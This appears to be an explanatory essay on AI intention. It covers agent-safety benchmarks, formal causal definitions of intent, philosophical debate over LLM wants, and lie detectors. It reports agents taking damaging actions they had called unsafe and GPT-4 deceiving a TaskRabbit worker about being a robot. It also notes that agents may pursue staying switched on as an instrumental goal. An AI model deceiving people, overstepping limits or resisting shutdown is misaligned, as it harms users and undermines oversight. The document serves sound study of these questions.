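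For each attempt, a language model judged whether the agent showed the undesired intention and whether it carried it out. These judgments agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time. Averaged over nine models, agents showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. The gap was widest for small models. Llama-3.2-11B showed the intention in 88.8% of tasks but carried it out in only 17.7%. Claude Opus 4 showed it least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and carried it out in 38.9%. Llama did less damage mainly because it was less competent, so a test that measured only damage would have ranked it as safer than Claude Opus 4 despite its higher rate of intention.

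"Intention" here again means what the agent's words and actions point towards. In some runs, the words and actions conflict. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that opening the files to everyone was insecure, recommended restricting them to their owner, and then opened them to everyone. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked. From a person, such notes would be good evidence of knowledge or recklessness. Both agents objected but went ahead, so a grader who finds no harmful plan in an agent's reasoning can't conclude that the harm was a slip.

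Many of these tasks test cooperative harm, because the user explicitly asks for the step that does the damage. The unread script is closer to an accident. BLIND-ACT groups the two together, which is reasonable for a developer who wants agents to think before acting, but its average is a poor measure of how often an agent goes against its instructions.

### Frequency, damage and refusals

These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to harm an ordinary user in everyday use. Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, and AutoElicit reworded its instructions until something went wrong. Searches like these can show that a failure exists and what triggers it, and even rare failures matter when millions of people use the same agent.

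The number of tasks that Jones and colleagues excluded implies that, with the original OSWorld wording, Haiku did something their judge called unsafe in at least one of five runs on 8 of the 66 tasks, and Operator did so on 10. Some of this behavior was probably mild, and the judge tends to be oversensitive to mild harm. Still, this is rough evidence that the agents didn't need specially chosen wording to act unsafely.

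Measuring the everyday rate of harm would take many runs. If harm happened once in 10,000 tasks, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Jones and colleagues paid roughly 70 cents per run to test Haiku on system tasks, so 30,000 runs would cost about $20,000. A large AI company could easily pay that, but it would be harder to get 30,000 realistic tasks and run them on computers as cluttered as users' own.

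Testers also have to choose between scoring the outcome and scoring the process. The newest benchmark of this kind, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, June 2026), scores the outcome. It keeps the instructions of 40 OSWorld tasks but alters the computer, for instance by adding files that a careless shortcut would overwrite. Each of the resulting 45 tasks can be completed safely, and the agent tested could already do the original versions. A program then checked the state of the machine for success and damage. The agent finished 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely.

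This method doesn't determine the agent's intent. The program finds the same overwritten file whether the agent planned to overwrite it or clicked in the wrong place. Using tasks the agent is able to do makes it less likely that inability caused the damage, though the agent could still have slipped. The program can find only the kinds of damage its designers anticipated. It would also give full marks to an agent that tried to delete the wrong folder and failed. Process scoring catches that attempt, but it relies on the agent's written reasoning and on a judge's reading of it.

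Testers have to decide how to score an agent that does nothing. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on AutoElicit and BLIND-ACT, because both count only harm. Shayegani and colleagues found that telling Claude Opus 4 to reflect before each step cut its rate of blind intentions from 63.3% to 21.1%, but they did not report whether the prompt also made it refuse ordinary tasks.

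Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan count safe successes separately, so excessive caution counts against an agent. When they added their best guardrail, a second model that reviews each action before the agent takes it, unsafe completions fell from 17 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), while safe completions stayed at 28. The guardrail apparently stopped two unsafe completions without getting the agent to finish those tasks safely. That is an improvement if the user would otherwise have lost a file, but it still leaves the task unfinished.

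## A formal definition of intention

Reviewers of these agents had to judge from written reasoning whether a harm was a goal, but some agents don't write out their reasoning. Another approach is to ask what the agent would have done if the harm had been certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a woman who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow without her help, she would stop watering them, so she intends to make them grow. She may also get her shoes wet, but she would still water the plants if her shoes were certain to get wet anyway, so the wet shoes are a side effect.

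*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) combines a model of cause and effect with a measure of what the agent prefers, and later work builds on it.

### Causal models and expected utility

A causal model consists of variables and equations that give the value of some variables in terms of others. For example, suppose an agent has a full disk and could delete a folder that holds both cached data (temporary copies that a program can recreate) and the only copy of a client's file. Three variables are enough to model this case, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. *D* represents whether the agent deletes the folder, *L* whether the client's file is lost, and *S* whether the disk has free space.

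If the cached data takes up nearly all the space, the equations are *L* = *D* and *S* = *D*, because deleting the folder destroys the file and, separately, frees the space. If the file itself fills the disk, the equations are *L* = *D* and *S* = *L*, because the space becomes free only when the file is gone.

Someone who only watched the agent delete folders would see the same result in both models. An intervention, which sets one variable from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged, shows the difference. If a fault destroys the file while the agent does nothing, the disk stays full in the first model but has free space in the second.

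A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. If this agent values free space at 10, deleting the folder at −1, and the loss of the file at 0, then deleting the folder has a utility of 9 and doing nothing has a utility of 0. When the agent is unsure what will happen, an action's *expected* utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If deletion had only a 60% chance of freeing the space, its expected utility would be 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

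### Means and side effects

Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of the action the agent took. Write EU(*b*; *O* as under *a*) for the expected utility of an alternative action *b* when an intervention gives the variable *O* whatever value it would have had under *a*. At its simplest, the agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if, for some alternative *b*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*; *O* as under *a*)

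In words, some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent if it had also produced this one result. The table applies the test to the loss of the client's file.

| What fills the disk | Delete the folder | Do nothing | Do nothing, but the file is lost anyway | The loss is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached data | 9 | 0 | 0 | a side effect |
| The client's file | 9 | 0 | 10 | an intended means |

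If cached data fills the disk, losing the file by other means would leave the disk full, and the agent would still choose to delete the folder. If the file itself fills the disk, losing it by other means would free the space without any penalty. A guarantee of free space would make doing nothing worth 10 in both cases, so the agent intends to free the space in both.

An agent can intend a means it dislikes. If losing the file were worth −2 to the agent, deletion would be worth 7 in both cases. Doing nothing while the file was lost anyway would be worth −2 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the verdicts would not change.

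The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and values each death at 50. If either person were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so under the test he intended neither death. The full definition therefore allows *O* to be part of a larger set of results that together pass the test, as long as no smaller part of the set passes. Without this condition, one could add any side effect to the set and call it intended.

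Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives are considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and running either costs 1. The philanthropist chooses the first, which is worth 8 after the cost. If the 5 schools were certain anyway, the second programme would be worth 9, so the schools alone pass the test and the definition implies that the philanthropist did not intend to support clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the schools and clinics pass only together, so both are intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose this "reference set" of alternatives. They suggest including the default action and perhaps whatever society regards as the moral choice, and they accept that people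 may disagree about the set.

Intending to affect something is also different from intending the result. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. To *bring about* a particular result intentionally, the agent must intend to affect the variable, consider that result possible, and prefer it to the other results it considers possible.

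### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The trolley problem illustrates the distinction between means and side effects. In it, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. In the basic version, the death is a side effect, because diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. In the "loop" version, the side track leads back to the five, and hitting the one person is a means of saving them, because only that stops the trolley.

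Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether the death in the loop version is intended depends on which variables the causal model uses. If the model has a single variable for the person's death, and the death stops the trolley, the death is intended. If it has separate variables for the trolley hitting the person and the person dying, only the collision is intended, because it would stop the trolley even if the person survived.

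Likewise, the model can use separate variables for the removal of the client's file from the disk and the client's permanent loss of it. Only the removal frees the space, so the client's loss becomes a side effect even when the file fills the disk. This description is accurate and could matter if a backup existed, but it would be a poor excuse if the agent knew that this was the only copy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using one variable for both events when the agent can't imagine the first without the second, which makes the verdict depend on how the agent represents the situation.

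### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention. It depends on how much the action raised the probability of the bad result, compared with an alternative, and on how costly that alternative was:

δ = max(0, P(result if *a*) − P(result if *b*))

blameworthiness relative to *b* = δ × (*N* − max(cost of *b* − cost of *a*, 0)) / *N*

The overall degree of blameworthiness, between 0 and 1, is the highest score among the alternatives. *N* is larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's cost lowers its score.

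Suppose that the agent's only alternative is to copy the folder to another machine before deleting it. This has a cost of 5 instead of 1, and the copy fails 20% of the time. Deleting the folder straight away raises the probability of losing the file from 0.2 to 1, so δ is 0.8. With *N* = 10, the extra cost of 4 reduces the agent's blameworthiness to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the agent could also do nothing, at no cost, its blameworthiness would be 1.

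These numbers are the same whether the loss is a means or a side effect. The probabilities also don't have to be the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability of harm that the doctor should have assigned. The formula can therefore cover negligence, which their definition of intention does not.

An agent can also intend harm without being blameworthy for it. In a well-known philosophical case, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a third man, Black, would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's choice did not make the death more likely, so Jones's blameworthiness is 0 even though he intended to kill. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) considers a similar case in which two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment. If each was certain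 that the other would fire, neither raised the probability of death, but both are clearly responsible. Beckers proposes that agents should minimise the probability of the outcome and, where possible, also the probability of causing it. Either assassin could have reduced the probability of causing the death by not firing.

### Side effects that are almost certain

Criminal law does not always excuse side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the 2018 definition to a plane owner who bombs the plane for the insurance money. Under that definition, the owner does not intend the passengers' deaths, because the owner would still need the bomb to collect the money even if the passengers were certain to die anyway. But in England and Wales, a jury can find the intent needed for murder if death was virtually certain and the defendant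 knew it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, this state of mind would count as knowledge.

Ashton therefore adds a definition of "oblique" intent. An agent that directly intends a result also obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect's probability, given either the action or the intended result, exceeds a chosen threshold. The second condition covers a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, where death is unlikely overall but certain if the owner's plan works. By this standard, the agent that deletes a folder of cached data obliquely intends to lose the client's file if it knows the file is there. The definition doesn't require a utility function for the side effect, so an observer doesn't need to know whether the agent cared about the client.

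### The 2024 definition

Ward and colleagues keep the central test but change which results count as intended. They use the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and scores points when people watch them. It scores the most points when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The 2018 definition requires an intended result to be the best one possible, so it implies that the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep, which is the one case the algorithm can't influence.

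Their definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, and it considers results in particular *settings*, meaning particular combinations of the chance factors in the model. An agent intentionally causes a result in a setting if three conditions hold:

- The result belongs to a set of results, each paired with a set of settings that includes this one.
- If those results were certain in those settings, whatever the agent did, some alternative policy would be at least as good as the one it chose.
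- No smaller set of results or settings would be enough.

Suppose an automatic clean-up frees the disk on half the nights, and the agent doesn't know which. Deleting the folder is still worth 9, but doing nothing is now worth 5. If the space were certain to become free on the nights without a clean-up too, doing nothing would be worth 10. The agent therefore intentionally frees the space on those nights. On the clean-up nights, the space would have become free anyway, so the agent does not intentionally cause this. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes a result, its decision is an actual cause of that result in the agent's model of the world.

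The definition also connects intention with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee must get the beans, work the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps, because it could leave any of them out of its plan if that step were certain to happen anyway. This matters for AI safety. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a robot could intend to stay on without being asked to.

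In a causal diagram, an agent can intend a result only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the result, to something it values. When cached data fills the disk, no arrow runs from the lost file to the free space, so the agent can't have intended the loss. There is such a path when the file itself fills the disk. Ward and colleagues show that an earlier formal account of instrumental goals has the same requirement. The path only makes intention possible, since the agent may have chosen its policy for other reasons.

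Like the 2018 definition, theirs covers only direct intent. It meets several of the requirements in Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), but not the requirement that side effects can be indirectly intended.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Researchers can't read a model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. An observer guarantees a result and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions are equivalent if the agent always adapts optimally and abandons its original policy whenever an alternative is just as good.

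They first applied the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers had trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course when the coin was in front of it, so under the definition it intended to get the coin. The two agents would have behaved the same way on the original levels.

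The other tests used GPT-4. Each one changed the prompt to say that a result had already happened, then checked whether the answer changed meaningfully.

| Situation | First response | Change to the prompt | New response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user may be having a heart attack and asks about taking aspirin | Call for emergency help and don't self-treat | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic | GPT-4 intended the user to get help |
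| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | It hints at a yellow fruit | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| The same | The same | The user says "apple" | It keeps hinting | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |

In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it, so getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended means.

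In the last test, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case teaching the user was unintentional. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the new wording changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

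Either way, the added sentence guaranteed a result but also drew attention to the danger, which alone could explain the refusal. The "apple" test is more convincing because it controls for the effect of mentioning any fruit. All of these demonstrations use individual conversations, and GPT-4 can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding which step in an agent's run led to a failure, handles this randomness by rerunning the agent many times after each change and comparing the distributions of outcomes. It also reruns steps with nothing changed, and doing so here would show how often GPT-4's answer varies by chance. Researchers have since used resampling to study real incidents.

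### Agents that act under uncertainty

A self-driving car with imperfect sensors won't always choose the best action, even for its own goals. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, therefore measure how close a car's behaviour comes to the best strategy for causing an event, such as a collision. They calculate the probability of the event under the car's own policy (*P*), under the policy that makes it most likely (*P*max), and under the one that makes it least likely (*P*min). Two measures follow:

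scope of agency = *P*max − *P*min

intention-quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated an accident in which a car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. The car's intention-quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so it had too little influence over the collision for them to reach a verdict. They then varied the ice, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.86 and the scope of agency 0.52, both above their thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5 for evidence of intentional behaviour. A second driving policy scored 0.53 after 100 scenarios, which was inconclusive. A third scored 0.14, which they took as evidence that it was not trying to hit the pedestrian.

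The method can be applied to imperfect agents, but it does not distinguish means from side effects. In both disk examples, deleting the folder makes the loss certain and doing nothing prevents it, so the intention-quotient is 1 whether or not the loss helps the agent. A car that ignored pedestrians to arrive sooner could also score highly. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say the method provides only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it does not show what the agent believes. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment.

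### Who supplies the preferences?

In the disk example, the loss was worth 0 to the agent by assumption. Suppose it was instead worth 2, perhaps because training had rewarded the agent for deleting client files. When cached data fills the disk, deletion is now worth 11. Doing nothing is worth 10 if only the free space is guaranteed, 2 if only the loss is guaranteed, and 12 if both are. Doing nothing is better than deletion only when both are guaranteed, so the loss is part of the agent's reason and is therefore intended. An investigator's conclusion about intent thus depends largely on which of these preferences they assume the agent has.

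Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not simply "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right decision rule. They suggest trying sets of probabilities and other decision rules. Ashton adds that their definition needs utilities even for situations that make no sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. An observer can at least make a reasonable guess at an animal's utilities. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain much of what animals do, but that language models have no comparable list.

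The behavioural test doesn't require a utility function, but it still requires a causal model that matches the agent's own. This is a serious limitation for an agent like PocketOS's, which later wrote that it had thought its command would affect only the test copy. If that was true, a causal model in which the command also affects the live data would be the wrong one for judging what the agent intended.

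### Inconsistent preferences

A language model may not have one stable set of preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas, including animals and public policy. A single ranking for each model and area correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices researchers held back. But the paper also found a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so a model's stated choices may be a poor guide to the utilities behind its actions.

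*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) is more sceptical. If a model prefers A to B in 70% of trials and B to C in 80%, standard theories of noisy choice imply that it should prefer A to C in at least 80%. Every model tested broke this rule significantly often on every dataset, even after the researchers controlled for prompts, option order and option labels. A single ranking with random noise therefore could not explain the results.

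Both findings could be true, since a single ranking might predict most choices while the exceptions follow their own pattern. But the exceptions may matter a great deal for the definition of intention. If a model switches between a ranking in which a client's file matters and one in which it doesn't, what it preferred depends on which ranking was active when it ran the command.

Models also fall short of maximising anything. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models do not fully use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. These findings make the behavioural test harder to interpret. An agent might ignore a guaranteed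 result because it failed to notice it, or change course because the new sentence distracted it.

Ward and colleagues reply that GPT-4 adapts to a wide range of tasks well enough for their theorem to hold approximately, but they say it is unclear how far language models meet its assumptions. The test is probably most useful when the agent's behaviour is stable across many wordings and changes only when the wording guarantees the result in question.

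### Thermostats and frozen models

Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test could attribute intention to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat, for example, seems to pass. It leaves the heater off when sunshine keeps the room warm, which suggests that it runs the heater with the intention of warming the room. They reply that the attribution becomes more appropriate the better one can model a system as a rational agent.

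*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents more strictly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in cold weather, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Their policy is fixed once training ends, so the agent in this sense is the training process.

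This is a problem for the tests on GPT-4. A thermostat's rule, "heat when cold", stays the same on a warm day, and only its action changes. Likewise, GPT-4's parameters stay the same when a user mentions an ambulance, and only its answer changes. If a different answer is enough to show a different policy, the thermostat also passes the test. If it isn't, GPT-4 may fail, and any intention would belong to the process that trained it. Ward and colleagues argue that language models do adapt, because they can learn from information in the prompt.

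An equivalent of the rewired heater could help settle this. An experimenter could tell the disk agent that deleted files on this machine go to a recycle folder and still take up space. If the agent then looked for another way to free up disk space, it would be doing something a thermostat can't.

Some researchers would attribute intention more readily. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a legal account of intent to simple learners that repeat whatever earned rewards in the past, without planning. The account requires only that someone wants a result, believes the action might bring it about and acts because of that belief. A reward could stand in for the want, but the paper acknowledges that calling the learned habit a belief may stretch the word too far. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition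 to the design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This version suits a system built to deceive, but not an agent that finds a harmful shortcut its designers never considered.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring intention by degrees. Their test scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averages the scores to decide how much oversight it needs. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision gets about 3. They have not yet validated the test. Unlike the formal definitions, it does not distinguish intended harm from side effects, so the same agent would get the same score whether the client's file was in its way or merely in the same folder.

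## The philosophical dispute over whether ChatGPT has wants

Formal definitions of intention start from what an agent prefers. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model prefers anything, and many now use ChatGPT as the test case.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts an episode that can be used to compare the rival views. Safety testers gave GPT-4, a model that has since run ChatGPT, access to TaskRabbit, a site where people take on odd jobs. GPT-4 asked a worker there to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then gave the worker a false excuse about poor eyesight.

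From a person, that would be a plain case of intending to deceive. With GPT-4 it depends on what intending requires.

### Reasons, causes and plans

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. A man at a pump who is asked why he is pumping may say "to fill the tank", which gives his reason. If he says he hadn't realised he was pumping, the action wasn't intentional. Anscombe added that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves. GPT-4 can give reasons when asked, but it may infer them from the transcript, as an outsider would. If so, it lacks the knowledge without observation that Anscombe described.

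Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in 1963 that a reason consists of a desire and a belief that the action will help satisfy it, and that a person acts for that reason only if the two cause the action. He later gave an example in which they cause it in the wrong way. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause the fall, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Similarly, GPT-4's sentence about hiding what it was could have led to the excuse only because it resembled a scene from science fiction, or it could have had no effect on the excuse.

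Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) adds the condition that intentions belong to plans, which persist, rule out conflicting options and raise new problems about how to carry them out. Someone who intends to catch the 8.15 train stops debating whether to go, turns down a breakfast invitation and starts looking for the ticket, while someone who only wants to travel might do none of this.

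A chatbot can fail to commit to a choice even in a parlour game. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object but doesn't settle on one. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, so a player who asks for the final answer again may get a different object. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. An easy fix is to have the chatbot first write down an object in a hidden monologue, so that it has something to stick to.

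Coding agents do this on a larger scale. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) points out that they often write a list of steps, follow it, run tests and change course when a step fails. This is close to what Bratman described, at least for the length of a session. The same model could therefore meet his condition when it works as an agent but not in a quick chat.

### Wants as predictions

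Daniel Dennett held that people can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what someone designed it to do, or by assuming that it wants certain things and acts sensibly to get them. He called the second method the *design stance* and the third the *intentional stance*. People can take the intentional stance toward a model without looking inside it. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the design stance is enough for a hammer or an ordinary program, but that knowing about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone trying to get a useful answer from a chatbot.

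*AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for Dennett, attributing beliefs and desires to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Successful prediction is not enough, because thermometers might then have beliefs too, and nobody understands a thermometer better by supposing that it wants to report the temperature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes more cautiously from Dennett's criterion that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

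Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the family of views known as interpretationism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to their summary, quoted by Smolin and Wilder in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, we find out what ChatGPT wants by comparing how well different candidate sets of beliefs and desires predict its actions.

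| Candidate desire | What it predicts well | What it predicts badly |
|---|---|---|
| To predict the next word accurately | Fluent continuations of almost any text | ChatGPT could make its own text easy to predict by repeating one word, but it doesn't |
| To be helpful, honest and harmless | Most answers and refusals | Flattery, and the lie to the worker unless helpfulness outweighs honesty |
| To please the user | Flattery and quick apologies | Refusals and unwelcome corrections |
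| To do what the current conversation calls for | Playing chess in one chat and writing poems in another | Habits that stay the same across chats |

What a process selects for can differ from what its product wants. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet many people want no children. People often pick the first candidate because it describes how the initial training works, but that doesn't establish what ChatGPT wants. The second candidate probably works best for ordinary chats, though nobody could have used it to predict the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering.

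None of the four does well if small changes in wording make ChatGPT behave quite differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they offer two replies. The first is that each session produces a separate agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the sessions, and that a model which contradicts itself is sometimes lying.

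The second reply is riskier because, as Wilder notes in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. Positing a hidden goal is justified only if it predicts something that the visible behaviour hadn't already suggested. The first reply is easier to test, because an agent that wants to win at chess should keep trying to win until the game is over.

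Smolin and Wilder tested the belief half of the theory. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. If a model holds a belief about a case, a single number for the strength of that belief, estimated from some of its answers, should predict the rest. For the most capable models, predictions from this number generally ranked the remaining answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much less coherent.

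This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models, at least on questions with two possible answers. It is weaker evidence about wants, because many of the questions specified the model's goal by giving the penalty for a mistake or the payoff of a bet. The earlier findings that models' preferences break the usual rules of consistency suggest that their wants may be less orderly than their beliefs.

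Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of coding agents impressive but hesitate for three reasons. The user supplies the goal, the agent usually starts each session with no memory, and training may have left it with a patchwork of habits that respond to prompts rather than a coherent set of aims. The first two seem weak objections to intent, since employees also get their goals from someone else and a person with severe amnesia can still intend to make tea. The third is a better objection, because the apparent goal of an agent with such a patchwork could disappear as soon as the prompt changed.

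### The character's wants

Shanahan and colleagues would attribute the intent to deceive the worker to a character the model is playing. Hidden instructions cast the model as a helpful assistant, and it continues the text with what such an assistant would say. If the conversation starts to resemble a story about a machine with a secret, the model draws on the novels and film scripts in its training data to continue it. They call this "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no schemer with its own agenda behind the character.

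The account still distinguishes lies from mistakes. If a chatbot is making things up, regenerating its answer produces a wide variety of falsehoods, but if it is playing someone honest and has outdated information, it repeats the same one. A chatbot playing a liar may also repeat itself, but it has to fit its lies to what the listener already knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine one playing a crooked car dealer, who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage. A tester could detect this deception by playing both buyers.

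A chatbot that plays a thief and has access to a bank account can really empty it. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and say that the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one then starts to look moot. The word "role-play" also raises a deeper difficulty. A human actor has wants apart from the role, and would drop the part if the theatre caught fire. On the role-play account, there is nobody behind the chatbot's character, so "only playing" has nothing to contrast with.

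A point in the view's favour is its useful prediction that the apparent wants should change when the story does. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives this some support. It describes steering Google's Gemma 2 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, away from its usual assistant character. When told to act as a judge and asked who it was, the normal model answered that it was an AI designed to emulate a judge, while the steered model declared itself to be Judgement, "forged in the fires of the Legal Forge". The assistant therefore seems to be a role that a model can leave.

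But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had only learned to predict text. They warned that the distinction between the model and its characters might start to break down after further training, and ChatGPT has been trained extensively to play one character. If that character appears in nearly every conversation and behaves consistently, there is less reason to distinguish it from the model.

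In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can infer the goals of a text's likely author and represent them internally, and that these representations shape what the model writes much as a speaker's intentions shape speech. On this view, the deceiver in the TaskRabbit conversation would be a character, but its goal would also be a real state of the network that helped to produce the lie.

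### Looking inside the network

Other philosophers, known as representationalists, hold that intent requires such an inner state. Two systems could behave alike while only one had a want that caused its behaviour, as in Davidson's account.

Models represent things beyond the words in their input. Goldstein and Levinstein use the example of Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which such internal states causally affected models' outputs. They conclude that the evidence for representations is strong, but leave open whether models have wants.

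Finding that a model represents something does not show that it wants anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a network would not show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete thought would not show that the system wants it, because the system might believe it or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. If a probe found "the worker thinks I am human" in GPT-4, this could be a goal or a guess about the worker. Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a continuous record of a system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

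Nobody has built a reliable method of reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined two attempts. Probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones failed on simple variations, such as statements containing "not". A probe learns whatever best sorts its training examples, which may be truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as sounding like an encyclopedia. The failure doesn't show that models have no beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann also reject several arguments that models can't have them.

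*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) shows that the problem remains with newer methods. Cooney tested four lie detectors on 31 models that were told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney had confirmed from the models' written reasoning. The three detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning stayed accurate, at 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen beliefs that showed up there.

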